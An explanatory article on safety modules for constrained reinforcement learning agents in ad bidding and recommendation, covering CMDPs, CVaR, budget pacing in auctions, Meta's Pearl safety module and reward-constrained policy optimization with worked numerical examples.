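# Safety modules for constrained reinforcement learning agents in recommendation and advertising

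## What constrained agents, risk limits and ad auctions are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Companies use it to choose which videos to recommend, which notifications to send and how much to bid for an advertising slot. An agent trained only to maximize reward will incur any cost that increases its reward, so engineers add a safety module, a component that keeps the agent within a limit on cost, risk or loss of performance.

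Such modules draw on research in safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to maximize expected reward in problems where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or to respect safety constraints, during learning, after deployment or both. "Safety" in this broad sense can mean keeping a robot arm below the torque that would wreck a motor. In advertising and recommendation, it mostly means not wasting an advertiser's money and not making a working product worse.

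### An agent that bids for advertising space

A shoe shop might give an advertising platform 1,000 dollars for a week-long campaign. Whenever someone opens a page with a free slot, the platform auctions the right to show one ad there once (an impression). *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) notes that a campaign typically enters thousands or millions of these auctions. The shop therefore relies on software to bid within the budget and often toward a cost target, which the industry calls auto-bidding.

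For a reinforcement learning agent, the campaign is a sequence of decisions, and the state is the situation in which the agent makes each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Meta bidding system in which the agent observes, among other things, the share of the budget already spent, the share of opportunities already past and the average bid so far. The complete state would also include the rival campaigns, most of which the agent cannot observe. The action is the bid, and the reward is the value of the auctions the campaign then wins. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. For example, it might lower the bid by a tenth if 60 percent of the budget is spent and half the week remains.

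An action that brings more reward now can reduce rewards later. The Q-value includes both: it is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state and following its policy from then on. Suppose the shop has 200 dollars left on Friday morning. A high bid would bring five purchases in the next hour and ten over the rest of the week, while a low bid would bring two now and sixteen later. The Q-values are 15 and 18, so the low bid is better although it earns less at once. Most formulas also multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its size. Costs can have Q-values too, defined the same way.

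The agent has to estimate these numbers. If a few unlucky results lead it to estimate 12 for the low bid, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will never bid low again and never correct the mistake. It can correct such mistakes through exploration, which means occasionally trying an action other than the one it currently rates highest. On a live platform, each of these trials spends someone's money.

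Offline reinforcement learning avoids the trials by learning a policy from logged data, usually the decisions of whatever system ran before. According to Rawat, its characteristic failure is that the learner can assign unrealistic values to actions that are not in the log. If every past bid was between $1 and $3 and higher bids did better, a curve fitted to those bids may well keep rising beyond $3 and lead the learner to bid $9, because nothing in the data contradicts it. Offline methods therefore lower the estimated value of actions missing from the log, or keep the new policy close to the one that produced the log.

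### Limits on cost

The standard way to state a problem with both a reward and a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and also a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the designer sets a limit $d$. The task is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

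The agent aims to maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below $d$. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, written on a separate line.

A limit lowers the best possible return when it rules out the policy that would otherwise earn the most. Rawat simulates a factory that earns profit and emits carbon, with emissions limited to 30 percent of what the most profitable policy would emit. The best possible return is 273 without the limit and 186 with it. An agent that learned by trial and error, with an adjustable penalty on emissions (a Lagrange multiplier), earned 178 and stayed under the limit on average.

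The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains this as blending strategies to meet the limit exactly. Suppose an aggressive way of bidding brings a reward of 10 at a cost of 6, a cautious one brings 4 at a cost of 2, and the limit is 4. Tossing a coin to choose between them before each campaign gives an average reward of 7 at an average cost of 4. This satisfies the CMDP even though about half of the campaigns cost 6, because the limit applies to the average over many campaigns and not to each one.

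*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to formulate a safety constraint. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies to a total or to each step, and whether it must hold on average or with certainty.

A limit on every decision requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at each step. Suppose an advertiser will pay at most 3 dollars per click and 8 dollars in total. Four clicks at 1, 1, 1 and 5 dollars meet the total limit, but the last one exceeds the per-click limit. Four clicks at 3 dollars each meet the per-click limit but total 12 dollars. Meeting one limit doesn't guarantee meeting the other, so a system that needs both has to enforce both.

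The remaining kind concerns rare, large costs. For example, if cost is the money a campaign loses, one policy might lose $2 in 95 campaigns out of 100 and $42 in the other five, an average of $4, while another loses $4.50 every time. Both satisfy a limit of $5 on the average, and a learner that considers only average cost will choose the first, despite its occasional large losses. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) gives this tendency as the reason to replace the average with a measure of risk.

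The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst given share of cases. For a cost $X$ and a share α, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X \ge F_X^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big],$$

where $F_X^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that only the worst share α of cases reach or exceed. At α = 5 percent the first policy has a CVaR of 42 and the second of 4.50, so a CVaR limit of 10 throws out the first and keeps the second. (Some papers call the same quantity CVaR at 95 percent.) Putting CVaR in place of the expectation in the cost line turns a CMDP into its risk-averse version, for which *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) developed learning algorithms.

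Even a very good policy can have a large gap between its average and tail results. In another of Rawat's simulations, a shop orders stock against demand that occasionally spikes. The policy with the best possible average earns 40.4 per run, but it loses an average of 51.5 in its worst 5 percent of runs. A practical drawback of tail limits is that they rely on few data points. The worst 5 percent of 200 campaigns is ten campaigns, and an average over ten is an unreliable guide.

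### Second-price auctions and the scaled bid

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An impression's value to the shop depends on who sees it. Afiouni and Kroer describe the usual calculation, which multiplies the value of a click by the predicted chance of one. If a click is worth 2 dollars and the model predicts a 1.5 percent chance of one, the impression is worth 3 cents.

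In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who has no budget limit and wants the largest surplus of value over payment should therefore bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Suppose the item is worth 10. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, in which case the bidder pays more than the item is worth. If it bids 8, it misses a profitable purchase whenever the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, and otherwise the result is the same.

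This no longer holds when the bidder has a budget, because money spent in one auction is unavailable in the next. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (2021) describes the constraint as linking all the auctions together. The following example, with a budget of 7 and three impressions, is small enough to work by hand. The bidder divides each value by the scaling factor to get the bid.

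| Impression | Value | Price | Value ÷ price | Bid at factor 1 | Bid at factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2.50 | 10 (wins) | 6.67 (wins) |
| B | 6 | 3 | 2.00 | 6 (wins) | 4.00 (wins) |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 4 (wins) | 2.67 (loses) |

A factor of 1, or bidding the full value, would win all three and spend 10. A factor of 1.5 wins A and B, spends exactly 7 and collects a value of 16. The bidder could instead bid full value until the money runs out, but then the outcome depends on the order of arrival. If C comes first and B second, the bidder spends 6, cannot afford A, which is the best of the three, and collects a value of 10. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) makes the general point that a bidder who can foresee running out should bid less aggressively early on.

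Dividing every value by the same factor sets a cut-off on value for money. In the table, a bidder with a factor of 1.5 buys whatever offers more than 1.5 of value per dollar of price. To see why, suppose the bidder wants the largest sum of value minus payment, and each budget dollar carries an extra price α because it could buy something else. An impression with value $v$ and price $p$ is worth having when $v - p - \alpha p > 0$, that is, when $p < v/(1+\alpha)$. A bid of $v/(1+\alpha)$ in a second-price auction wins in just those cases. In the example α is 0.5, so the factor $1+\alpha$ is 1.5. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, derives the formula for every truthful auction, meaning one in which an unconstrained bidder does best by bidding the true value.

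Not all auctions are truthful. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid is a more complicated function of value. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows the right α in advance, since it depends on auctions that have not happened yet. Bidding software finds it by feedback. The software divides the budget by the number of auctions to get an allowance per auction, then lowers bids when the bidder pays more than the allowance and raises them, though never above the full value, when it pays less. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) describes this as the basis of the pacing algorithms that platforms run. It works well for one bidder in a steady market. But rivals adjust their own factors at the same time, so each campaign's spending also depends on everyone else's bids, and Afiouni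 and Kroer point out that even bidders who always respond optimally to each other can cycle without settling.

### Budgets and targets

Advertisers care about what they get for their money as well as how much they spend. Cost per click is spending divided by clicks. Cost per action is spending divided by conversions, which are purchases, sign-ups or anything else the advertiser counts as success. Return on spend is the value gained divided by the money spent. A ceiling on cost per action is therefore equivalent to a floor on return, since spending at most 5 dollars per purchase means getting at least one purchase for every 5 dollars. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical goal for an auto-bidder, which is to get as many conversions as possible for no more than 1,000 dollars in total and no more than 5 dollars each.

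That order leaves out surplus. The advertiser wants volume, and the target is an average, which changes the best bid. If we return to the three impressions, drop the budget, and require only that total value at least equal total spending, buying all three gives a value of 20 for 10 dollars. The bidder can then add a fourth impression worth 2 at a price of 5, because the total value of 22 still exceeds the total spending of 15. To win it, the bidder must bid more than two and a half times its value. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) accordingly works with bids at or above the true value when a return target is the only limit. A budget pushes the scaling factor above one, and a slack return target pulls it below one.

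The two kinds of limit also differ in how a platform can enforce them. A budget caps the total spend of every campaign. This is stricter than a CMDP constraint, which limits only the average total, but it is far easier to guarantee because the platform can track spending and stop bidding when the budget runs out. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns with an average daily budget of 10 dollars have a daily limit of 20 dollars, at which the system should stop showing ads. If it reacts late and 23 dollars' worth of clicks come in, the advertiser pays 20 dollars and Google absorbs the other 3.

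A target has no such switch. Suppose a campaign with a target of 5 dollars per purchase has spent 500 dollars on 80 purchases, or 6.25 each. Stopping now would leave the average at 6.25. The bidder can bring it down to 5 only by getting more purchases at a lower cost, such as another 100 at 4 dollars each, if that many are available at that price. The bidder also acts on predicted conversions, and the real ones arrive later and may be fewer. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* says only that the system "will try" to keep the average at the target, and that some conversions may cost more. It lists stronger competition, changes to the advertiser's website and wrong predictions among the reasons for a miss. Balseiro and colleagues call budgets hard and return targets soft for this reason.

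Platforms that enforce both a budget and a return target often built the budget controller first and added the return controller years later, sometimes in another department, so that one feeds its bid to the other. Balseiro and colleagues prove that in some markets this arrangement makes either the violation of the return target or the value lost grow in proportion to the number of auctions $T$. If the two controllers instead run side by side and the system submits the lower of their two bids, both quantities grow only like $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million auctions, that growth is on the scale of a thousand rather than a million.

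### Where a safety module can act

Engineers can build a limit into a learning system at four points, the last of which is just before an action takes effect. At that point, an action filter checks the action the policy has chosen and corrects or removes it if a rule forbids it, for example by cutting a 4-dollar bid to a ceiling of 3 dollars. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that strict per-step limits are hard to learn and that designers often leave them to outside filters, the more formal of which are called shields. A filter enforces its limit however bad the policy is. But it checks one action at a time, so a thousand 3-dollar bids in a row all pass unless the filter also keeps a running total, as a budget stop does.

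A module can also change the learning objective, by subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward or by replacing the average with CVaR. The agent can then plan around the limit, for example by saving money in the morning for better auctions in the evening, but this doesn't prevent violations while it is learning. In Rawat's factory, the penalty on emissions starts at zero and rises only when the agent exceeds its limit, so the agent has to break the limit to learn it, which is harmless in a simulator.

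When an agent learns on real customers, it makes sense to limit its exploration. A simple module allows trial bids only within 10 percent of what a trusted policy would bid, so if the policy would bid 2 dollars, the agent can try bids from 1.80 to 2.20. This keeps losses small, but the agent learns nothing about bidding 3 dollars. García and Fernández treat changes to exploration as one of the two main approaches in the field, and include methods that guide exploration with outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

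Finally, a module can decide which policies go live. Rawat's main example is Facebook's Horizon, a platform for running reinforcement learning in products. It logs every decision with the probability the old policy gave it, so engineers can use the log to estimate how a new policy would have performed. If the old policy sent a certain notification 10 percent of the time and the new one would send it 40 percent of the time, each logged send counts four times. The method fails for actions the old policy never took, because the log has no outcomes for them to reweight.

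Policies that appear to perform well on logged data move to an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly splits traffic or customers between two versions of a system. Because assignment is random, a holiday or a rival's sale affects both versions alike, and any difference beyond chance comes from the policy. Giving the new policy a small share of traffic also limits harm. If it performs 10 percent worse on 1 percent of the traffic, the platform's overall performance falls by 0.1 percent during the test.

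## Meta's Pearl library and its safety module

Pearl is an open-source library for building reinforcement learning agents, which Meta's Applied Reinforcement Learning team released in 2023. The team's journal article, *Pearl* (Zhu, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2024), argues that existing open-source libraries did not explicitly address several problems that matter in real products, including safety. In the feature table on Meta's *Pearl* website, Pearl is the only one of six libraries with a tick for safe decision making. One of the other five is ReAgent, formerly the Horizon platform, which Pearl replaced.

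A Pearl agent consists of separate parts. The policy learner estimates how good each action is, and its exploration module decides when to explore. The history summarization module condenses recent events into a state, which helps when a single observation leaves out something important. The safety module restricts or re-scores actions, and a replay buffer stores past experience for training.

The engineer can replace any of these parts without rewriting the rest, but not every combination works, so Pearl checks that the parts are compatible when the engineer assembles the agent. For example, some policy learners estimate a range of possible future rewards for each action and need a risk-sensitive safety module to turn that range into a single score for ranking actions.

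### One decision, step by step

Suppose the shoe shop's agent can bid 1, 2 or 4 dollars in the next auction, and the engineer has forbidden bids above 3 dollars. The steps below use example settings from the code samples in *Pearl*, a 2023 slide presentation by Zhu, Bhandari and Wan.

1. The agent receives an observation, such as the budget left and the result of the last auction. The history module feeds the last eight observations and actions through a small neural network, which summarizes them in 128 numbers. This summary is the state.
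2. The safety module's `filter_action` function takes the state and the list of possible bids, removes the 4-dollar bid and returns the other two.
3. The policy learner scores the 1-dollar and 2-dollar bids.
4. The exploration module picks the bid with the higher score 95 percent of the time. In the remaining 5 percent it picks at random from the same two bids. Engineers can turn this off once the agent is in service.
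5. The platform runs the auction. The agent stores the state, the bid and the result in its replay buffer, which holds 100,000 such records and discards the oldest first.
6. The policy learner draws a random batch of records from the buffer and uses them to correct its estimates.

The filter runs before exploration, so random trials also stay within the ceiling. Without it, an agent that chose randomly among three bids in 5 percent of auctions would make about 1,700 random 4-dollar bids in every 100,000 auctions, however low its estimate for that bid.

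### What the safety module can do

Zhu, de Salvo Braz and colleagues give the safety module three functions. It can filter actions, as described above, make the agent risk-averse, and keep the expected total cost under a limit by penalizing cost with an adjustable weight, a method the next section explains.

The filter is the simplest of the three, and the engineer has to supply its rule. The slides by Zhu and colleagues list only the other two as ready-made submodules. The rule also has to leave the agent at least one action, so if it can remove every bid on the list, the engineer needs to add a fallback such as bidding zero.

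The policy learner also has to account for the filter. When it estimates the value of an action, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the bid with the highest Q-value in that state is 4 dollars, with a Q-value of 20, but the filter forbids it and the best permitted bid has a Q-value of 14. If the learner uses 20, it overestimates the value of every action that leads to that state by 6, and the agent will favor those actions even though it can never place the 4-dollar bid. Pearl already handles a similar problem in recommendation, where the list of available items changes over time. The slides show the learner setting the Q-value of every unavailable action to minus infinity before it takes the maximum. It needs to do the same for forbidden actions during training.

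### Learning the whole distribution of returns

A filter works when the engineer can specify in advance which actions are unacceptable. Often, though, an action is fine on average but occasionally very bad. An ordinary Q-value measures only the average return, so Pearl's risk-sensitive module relies on a policy learner that estimates how returns vary.

The return is the total discounted reward that follows an action in one particular run. If the shop ran the same campaign many times from the same point, it would get many different returns, and the Q-value is their mean. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns, written $Z(s,a)$. *QUOTA* (2018) gives the equation that this distribution satisfies under a fixed policy:

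$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and the D means that the two sides have the same distribution. The return from the current state and action is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action.

A computer can store only a finite description of $Z$, so Pearl's learner represents the distribution by $N$ points of equal weight, as in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017). Each point estimates a quantile, the value that a given share of returns fall below. With ten points, the lowest estimates the return that 5 percent of runs fall below, the next estimates the return that 15 percent fall below, and so on up to 95 percent. As *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains, the average of the points serves as the Q-value, so the learner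 has both the ordinary estimate and the spread.

The method for learning the points is quantile regression, which penalizes errors in the two directions unequally. Let $u$ be an observed return minus the current estimate θ of the quantile at level τ. The loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.05, a return above the estimate raises it by 0.05 of a step, and a return below the estimate lowers it by 0.95 of a step. These changes balance when the estimate is at the 5 percent quantile, where one return in twenty falls below it, because 19 increases of 0.05 equal one decrease of 0.95. In practice, the learner uses a smoothed version, the Huber quantile loss, which is quadratic for small errors so that the estimates settle instead of jumping back and forth.

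The agent can learn after each step, before the campaign ends. It adds the reward it just received to each discounted point of the next state's best action. With ten points, this gives ten plausible returns. The learner compares each of its ten current estimates with each of these returns, making a hundred comparisons per record.

### Mean minus β times variance

The safety module then turns the points into a single score:

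$$\text{score}(s,a) = \text{mean}\big[Z(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\text{Var}\big[Z(s,a)\big].$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the designer chooses β. At β = 0 the agent ignores risk, and as β rises it gives up more average reward for a steadier result. The code samples in the slides use 0.1 and 0.2. The agent ranks actions by this score both when it acts and when it picks the best next action in training, so risk aversion also affects how it values earlier decisions.

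Zhu, de Salvo Braz and colleagues test the rule on a problem with one state and two actions. The steady action has an average reward of 6 with a variance of 1, and the variable action has an average reward of 10 with a variance of 9. Their scores are $6-\beta$ and $10-9\beta$, so the agent should switch from the variable action to the steady one as β rises past 0.5.

| β | Score of the steady action | Score of the variable action | Action the agent learned to take |
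|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | Variable |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 9.1 | Variable |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | Steady |

The runs matched the formula's predictions, which is a useful but easy check that the code works. At β = 0.1, the agent would still choose correctly if it estimated the variable action's variance at 40 instead of 9. None of the three settings is close to the point where the preferred action switches, which is where an error in the variance would matter most. The test also has only one state, so it doesn't involve delayed rewards, the main reason to use reinforcement learning.

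Whether an agent should choose the steady action here is also debatable. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the variable action's reward exceeds 6 about 91 percent of the time. In the worst 5 percent of cases, its reward averages 3.8, compared with 3.9 for the steady action. An agent with β = 1 therefore gives up 4 points of average reward to gain about 0.1 points in the worst cases.

### Where the rule goes wrong

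A variance penalty lowers the score for unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones. Suppose β is 0.25 and the agent must choose between a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The certain 0 has a score of 0. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so its score is 5 − 0.25 × 25 = −1.25, and the agent chooses the certain 0. No sensible attitude to risk would justify that choice, because the gamble never gives less than 0 and gives 10 half the time.

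Larger prizes make this worse. An even chance of 0 or $x$ has a score of $x/2 - \beta x^2/4$, which is negative whenever $x$ is more than $2/\beta$. At β = 0.25, the agent accepts a gamble with a prize of 7 but refuses one with a prize of 9. In advertising, most impressions bring nothing and a few bring a large sale, so an agent could learn to avoid the impressions that might lead to large orders.

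The right β also depends on the units of reward. If an engineer converts rewards from dollars to cents, means grow a hundredfold and variances ten-thousandfold. In Pearl's test, the β at which the agent switches to the steady action would fall from 0.5 to 0.005, so an agent with β = 0.1 would choose the steady action instead of the variable one. A β that works for a small shop may be far too cautious for a large retailer with bigger orders, unless the engineer rescales the rewards.

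With decisions in sequence, the rule can also contradict itself. Suppose a coin toss pays 10 on heads and ends the episode, while on tails the agent gets the choice above, between a certain 0 and the even chance of 0 or 10. Again β is 0.25, and there is no discounting. Consider the two possible plans before the toss:

- If the agent plans to gamble on tails, it ends up with 10 three times out of four. The mean is 7.5, the variance is 18.75 and the score is about 2.8.
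- If it plans to take the 0, it ends up with 10 half the time. The mean is 5, the variance is 25 and the score is −1.25.

The plan to gamble is better and has lower variance. But once the coin has landed on tails, the agent compares only what can still happen. It scores the gamble at −1.25 and the certain payment at 0, so it takes the payment. Pearl's agent scores each action from its present state, so it will always make this choice, and its policy will be worse by its own measure than the plan to gamble.

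### How well the agent can estimate risk

Even where mean minus variance is a reasonable goal, the agent has to estimate both from data, and a small number of quantile points can miss the rare losses that a safety module is supposed to catch. Suppose an action returns 5 in 98 percent of runs and −100 in the other 2 percent, so that its true mean is 2.9 and its variance is about 216. With ten points, the lowest represents the 5 percent quantile, which is 5, and the other nine also equal 5. Plain quantile regression would therefore converge to a mean of 5 and a variance of 0, and the agent would treat the action as safe. With 200 points, four would equal −100 and the estimate would be right, provided the agent had seen enough of these losses to learn from.

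Errors in the other direction also matter, because variance squares them. If all ten points should be at 5 and the learner puts one at −15, the mean drops from 5 to 3, but the variance jumps from 0 to 36. At β = 0.2 the score falls from 5 to −4.2, mostly because of the variance. *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) describes a general weakness of risk-sensitive methods, which is that minor errors in estimated returns can cause large errors in estimated risk. It adds that offline learning makes this worse, because the new policy leads to situations that differ from those in the log. This is relevant to bidding, where companies often train on logs.

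The score leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having little data. According to the slides, the learned distribution captures randomness in rewards and in what happens next. If an agent has tried a 9-dollar bid twice and both times it went well, the points for that bid may sit close together at a high value, and the agent will rate it as both profitable and safe, even though two tries are little evidence. Accounting for this uncertainty requires a separate safeguard, such as a filter on unfamiliar bids or an offline method that lowers the value of actions missing from the log.

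Finally, β applies a fixed penalty to variance rather than limiting it, so an action with enormous variance will still be chosen if its mean is high enough. An advertiser who wants to lose no more than 50 dollars in a bad week can only look for a suitable β by trying several values and checking the results.

Some of these problems come from using variance, and an engineer could keep the learned distribution but score actions with CVaR instead. If one action always returns 0 and another has an even chance of returning 0 or 10, the worst 5 percent of outcomes is 0 for both. CVaR therefore gives both the same score, and the higher mean can break the tie. CVaR also scales with the rewards, so changing dollars to cents doesn't change the ranking of actions. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, use CVaR with a quantile-based learner of this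 type. However, CVaR depends entirely on the lowest points of the distribution, so having too few of them would hurt it even more than variance.

### Use at Meta

Meta's website lists three applications for Pearl: recommender systems, bidding in ad auctions, and creative selection (choosing which version of an ad to show). All three use the policy learner, exploration and the replay buffer, but only ad bidding uses the safety module. This matches the slides, which list dangerous or risky states and actions as a difficulty in auction bidding, robotics and supply chains, but not in recommendation or creative selection. The bidding agent in the slides decides how much of a campaign's budget to allocate in the next minute, so its mistakes directly cost money.

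The table doesn't specify which of the three safety functions the bidding agent uses, or with what settings. Meta describes the applications as "in progress" and has published no results for a bidding agent with the safety module, including spending figures, violation counts or a comparison with the same agent without the module. The slides' figure of dozens of applications across the company refers to the team's central reinforcement learning platform, not to Pearl.

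The public record has changed little since the release. In January 2026, Meta still labelled the library a version 0.1 beta and described the three applications as in progress. The two tutorials on the site cover recommendation and contextual bandits, problems where each decision stands alone, and more are listed as planned for 2024. MeshKore's *Pearl* (2026), an entry in a third-party software directory, however, dates the repository's last activity to 18 May 2026. Meta has published live tests of reinforcement learning in ad bidding, but they concern a method for tuning an existing bidding formula from logged data (covered in a later section), not Pearl's safety module.

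## Reward-constrained policy optimization, Pearl's method for cost limits

Pearl's remaining safety function keeps the expected total cost under a limit. It uses reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. The usual alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for cost from the reward and try different sizes until the agent behaves acceptably. That takes many training runs, and a penalty that works on one task can fail badly on another. With RCPO, the engineer sets the limit, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training.

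### From a limit to a price

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ the cost that has to stay at or below $d$. The Lagrangian combines them into one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ can be viewed as the choice of an opponent who wants to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising λ. If the cost is below $d$, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves $L = J_R$. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore has the highest reward among those that meet the limit, so it solves the original problem.

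RCPO works in the other order. It looks for the best policy at a given λ, then for the λ that makes the result smallest. Kushwaha and colleagues note that both orders lead to the same value under certain conditions, which mathematicians call strong duality. The advantage of this order is that $\lambda d$ is a constant once λ is fixed. If the cost is a discounted total, the agent only has to maximize

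$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward. At $\lambda = 2$, an action with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 has an adjusted reward of 4.

To find the right price, the algorithm raises λ when the policy costs too much and lowers it when there is room to spare, with a step size η:

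$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

### Three updates at three speeds

RCPO trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much penalized reward will follow from each state. Training repeats three updates:

1. The critic changes fastest. After each step, its estimate for the current state moves toward $r - \lambda c$ plus the discounted estimate for the next state.
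2. The policy changes more slowly. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate.
3. The multiplier changes slowest, using the rule above and the cost measured in actual runs.

Because of these speeds, the critic can treat the policy as nearly fixed, and the policy can treat the price as nearly fixed.

The limit can apply to quantities other than a discounted total, such as a robot's average torque or its probability of crashing. A critic needs a quantity that splits into one step's cost plus the value of the next state, and these quantities may not split that way. RCPO therefore uses the discounted sum of per-step costs as a guide for training the critic and policy, but updates the multiplier using the real constraint.

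Tessler and colleagues prove that this process converges, with probability one, to a policy that meets the limit. The proof assumes bounded rewards, limited noise and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates. Its most demanding assumption is that every local minimum of the guiding cost meets the real limit. Otherwise, the agent could get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit because no small change would lower the guiding cost, even with a higher penalty. For a bidder, always bidding zero is a harmless minimum because it spends nothing, but nobody can check that a neural network has no harmful ones.

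The theorem doesn't guarantee the best policy that meets the limit, and the policy can violate the limit during training. The robot experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions. In them, the multiplier's step size shrinks by one part in a billion at a time "to avoid oscillations". Even if it shrank at every step of a million-step run, it would fall by only 0.1 percent. The theorem also requires the step sizes to add up to infinity, but step sizes that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum.

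### An example with two bids

Suppose the shoe shop can bid high or low in each auction. A high bid brings an average reward of 10 at a cost of 3, a low bid brings 6 at a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 2. The penalized rewards are $10 - 3\lambda$ and $6 - \lambda$. Both equal 4 at $\lambda = 2$. The high bid is better below that value and the low bid above it.

If the shop bids high in a share $p$ of auctions, its average cost is $1 + 2p$. The limit allows $p$ to be at most one half, so the best policy bids high in half of the auctions and earns 8. This policy meets the limit on average, but half of its decisions cost 3.

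The balancing price also measures how much extra reward the shop would get per unit increase in the cost limit. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 would allow 55 percent high bids and increase the reward by 0.2 to 8.2, a rate of 2 units of reward per unit of cost.

Finding this value of λ is not enough to find the policy, though. At λ = 2 every mix of the two bids scores 4, so the penalized reward does not favor the equal mix. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring action will bid high when λ is just below 2 and low when it is just above. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, Wei (2026) explains that this happens because constrained tasks have no equivalent of the equation that lets an ordinary agent pick one best action per state.

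The following simulation shows how this can cause oscillation. The multiplier starts at 0 and changes by 0.6 times the difference between the average cost and the limit. The share of high bids then moves 25 percentage points toward whichever bid scores better.

| Round | Share of high bids | Average cost | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
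| 4 | 100% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 75% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 25% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 75% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 100% | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Round 13 is identical to round 5, so the cycle repeats forever. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 2, but three of its eight rounds exceed the limit, as do the first four rounds of training. An engineer who stopped training in round 12 would get a policy that always bids high.

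The cost cycles because the multiplier lags behind the policy. In round 6 the policy has reached the ideal mix, but the multiplier is still at 2.7 because the cost exceeded the limit in earlier rounds, so the share of high bids keeps falling. Reducing the step to 0.06 doesn't help, since the cost goes through the same eight-round cycle and the opening violation lasts 34 rounds instead of four. Setting λ to its best value for the current policy would be worse. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the best value is zero whenever the cost is under the limit and the highest allowed value whenever it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "bang-bang" response.

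The example also exposes a weakness in the convergence proof, which treats the policy as having converged at each value of the multiplier. The multiplier is moving toward 2, where there is no single policy to converge to.

### The original experiments

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a simulated Mars rover that crosses a grid containing rocks. Shorter routes pass more rocks, and each move has a 5 percent chance of going in a random direction. They limited the probability of a crash to 1 percent in one test and 50 percent in another. In both tests, RCPO learned faster and with less variation between runs than a Lagrangian method without a critic.

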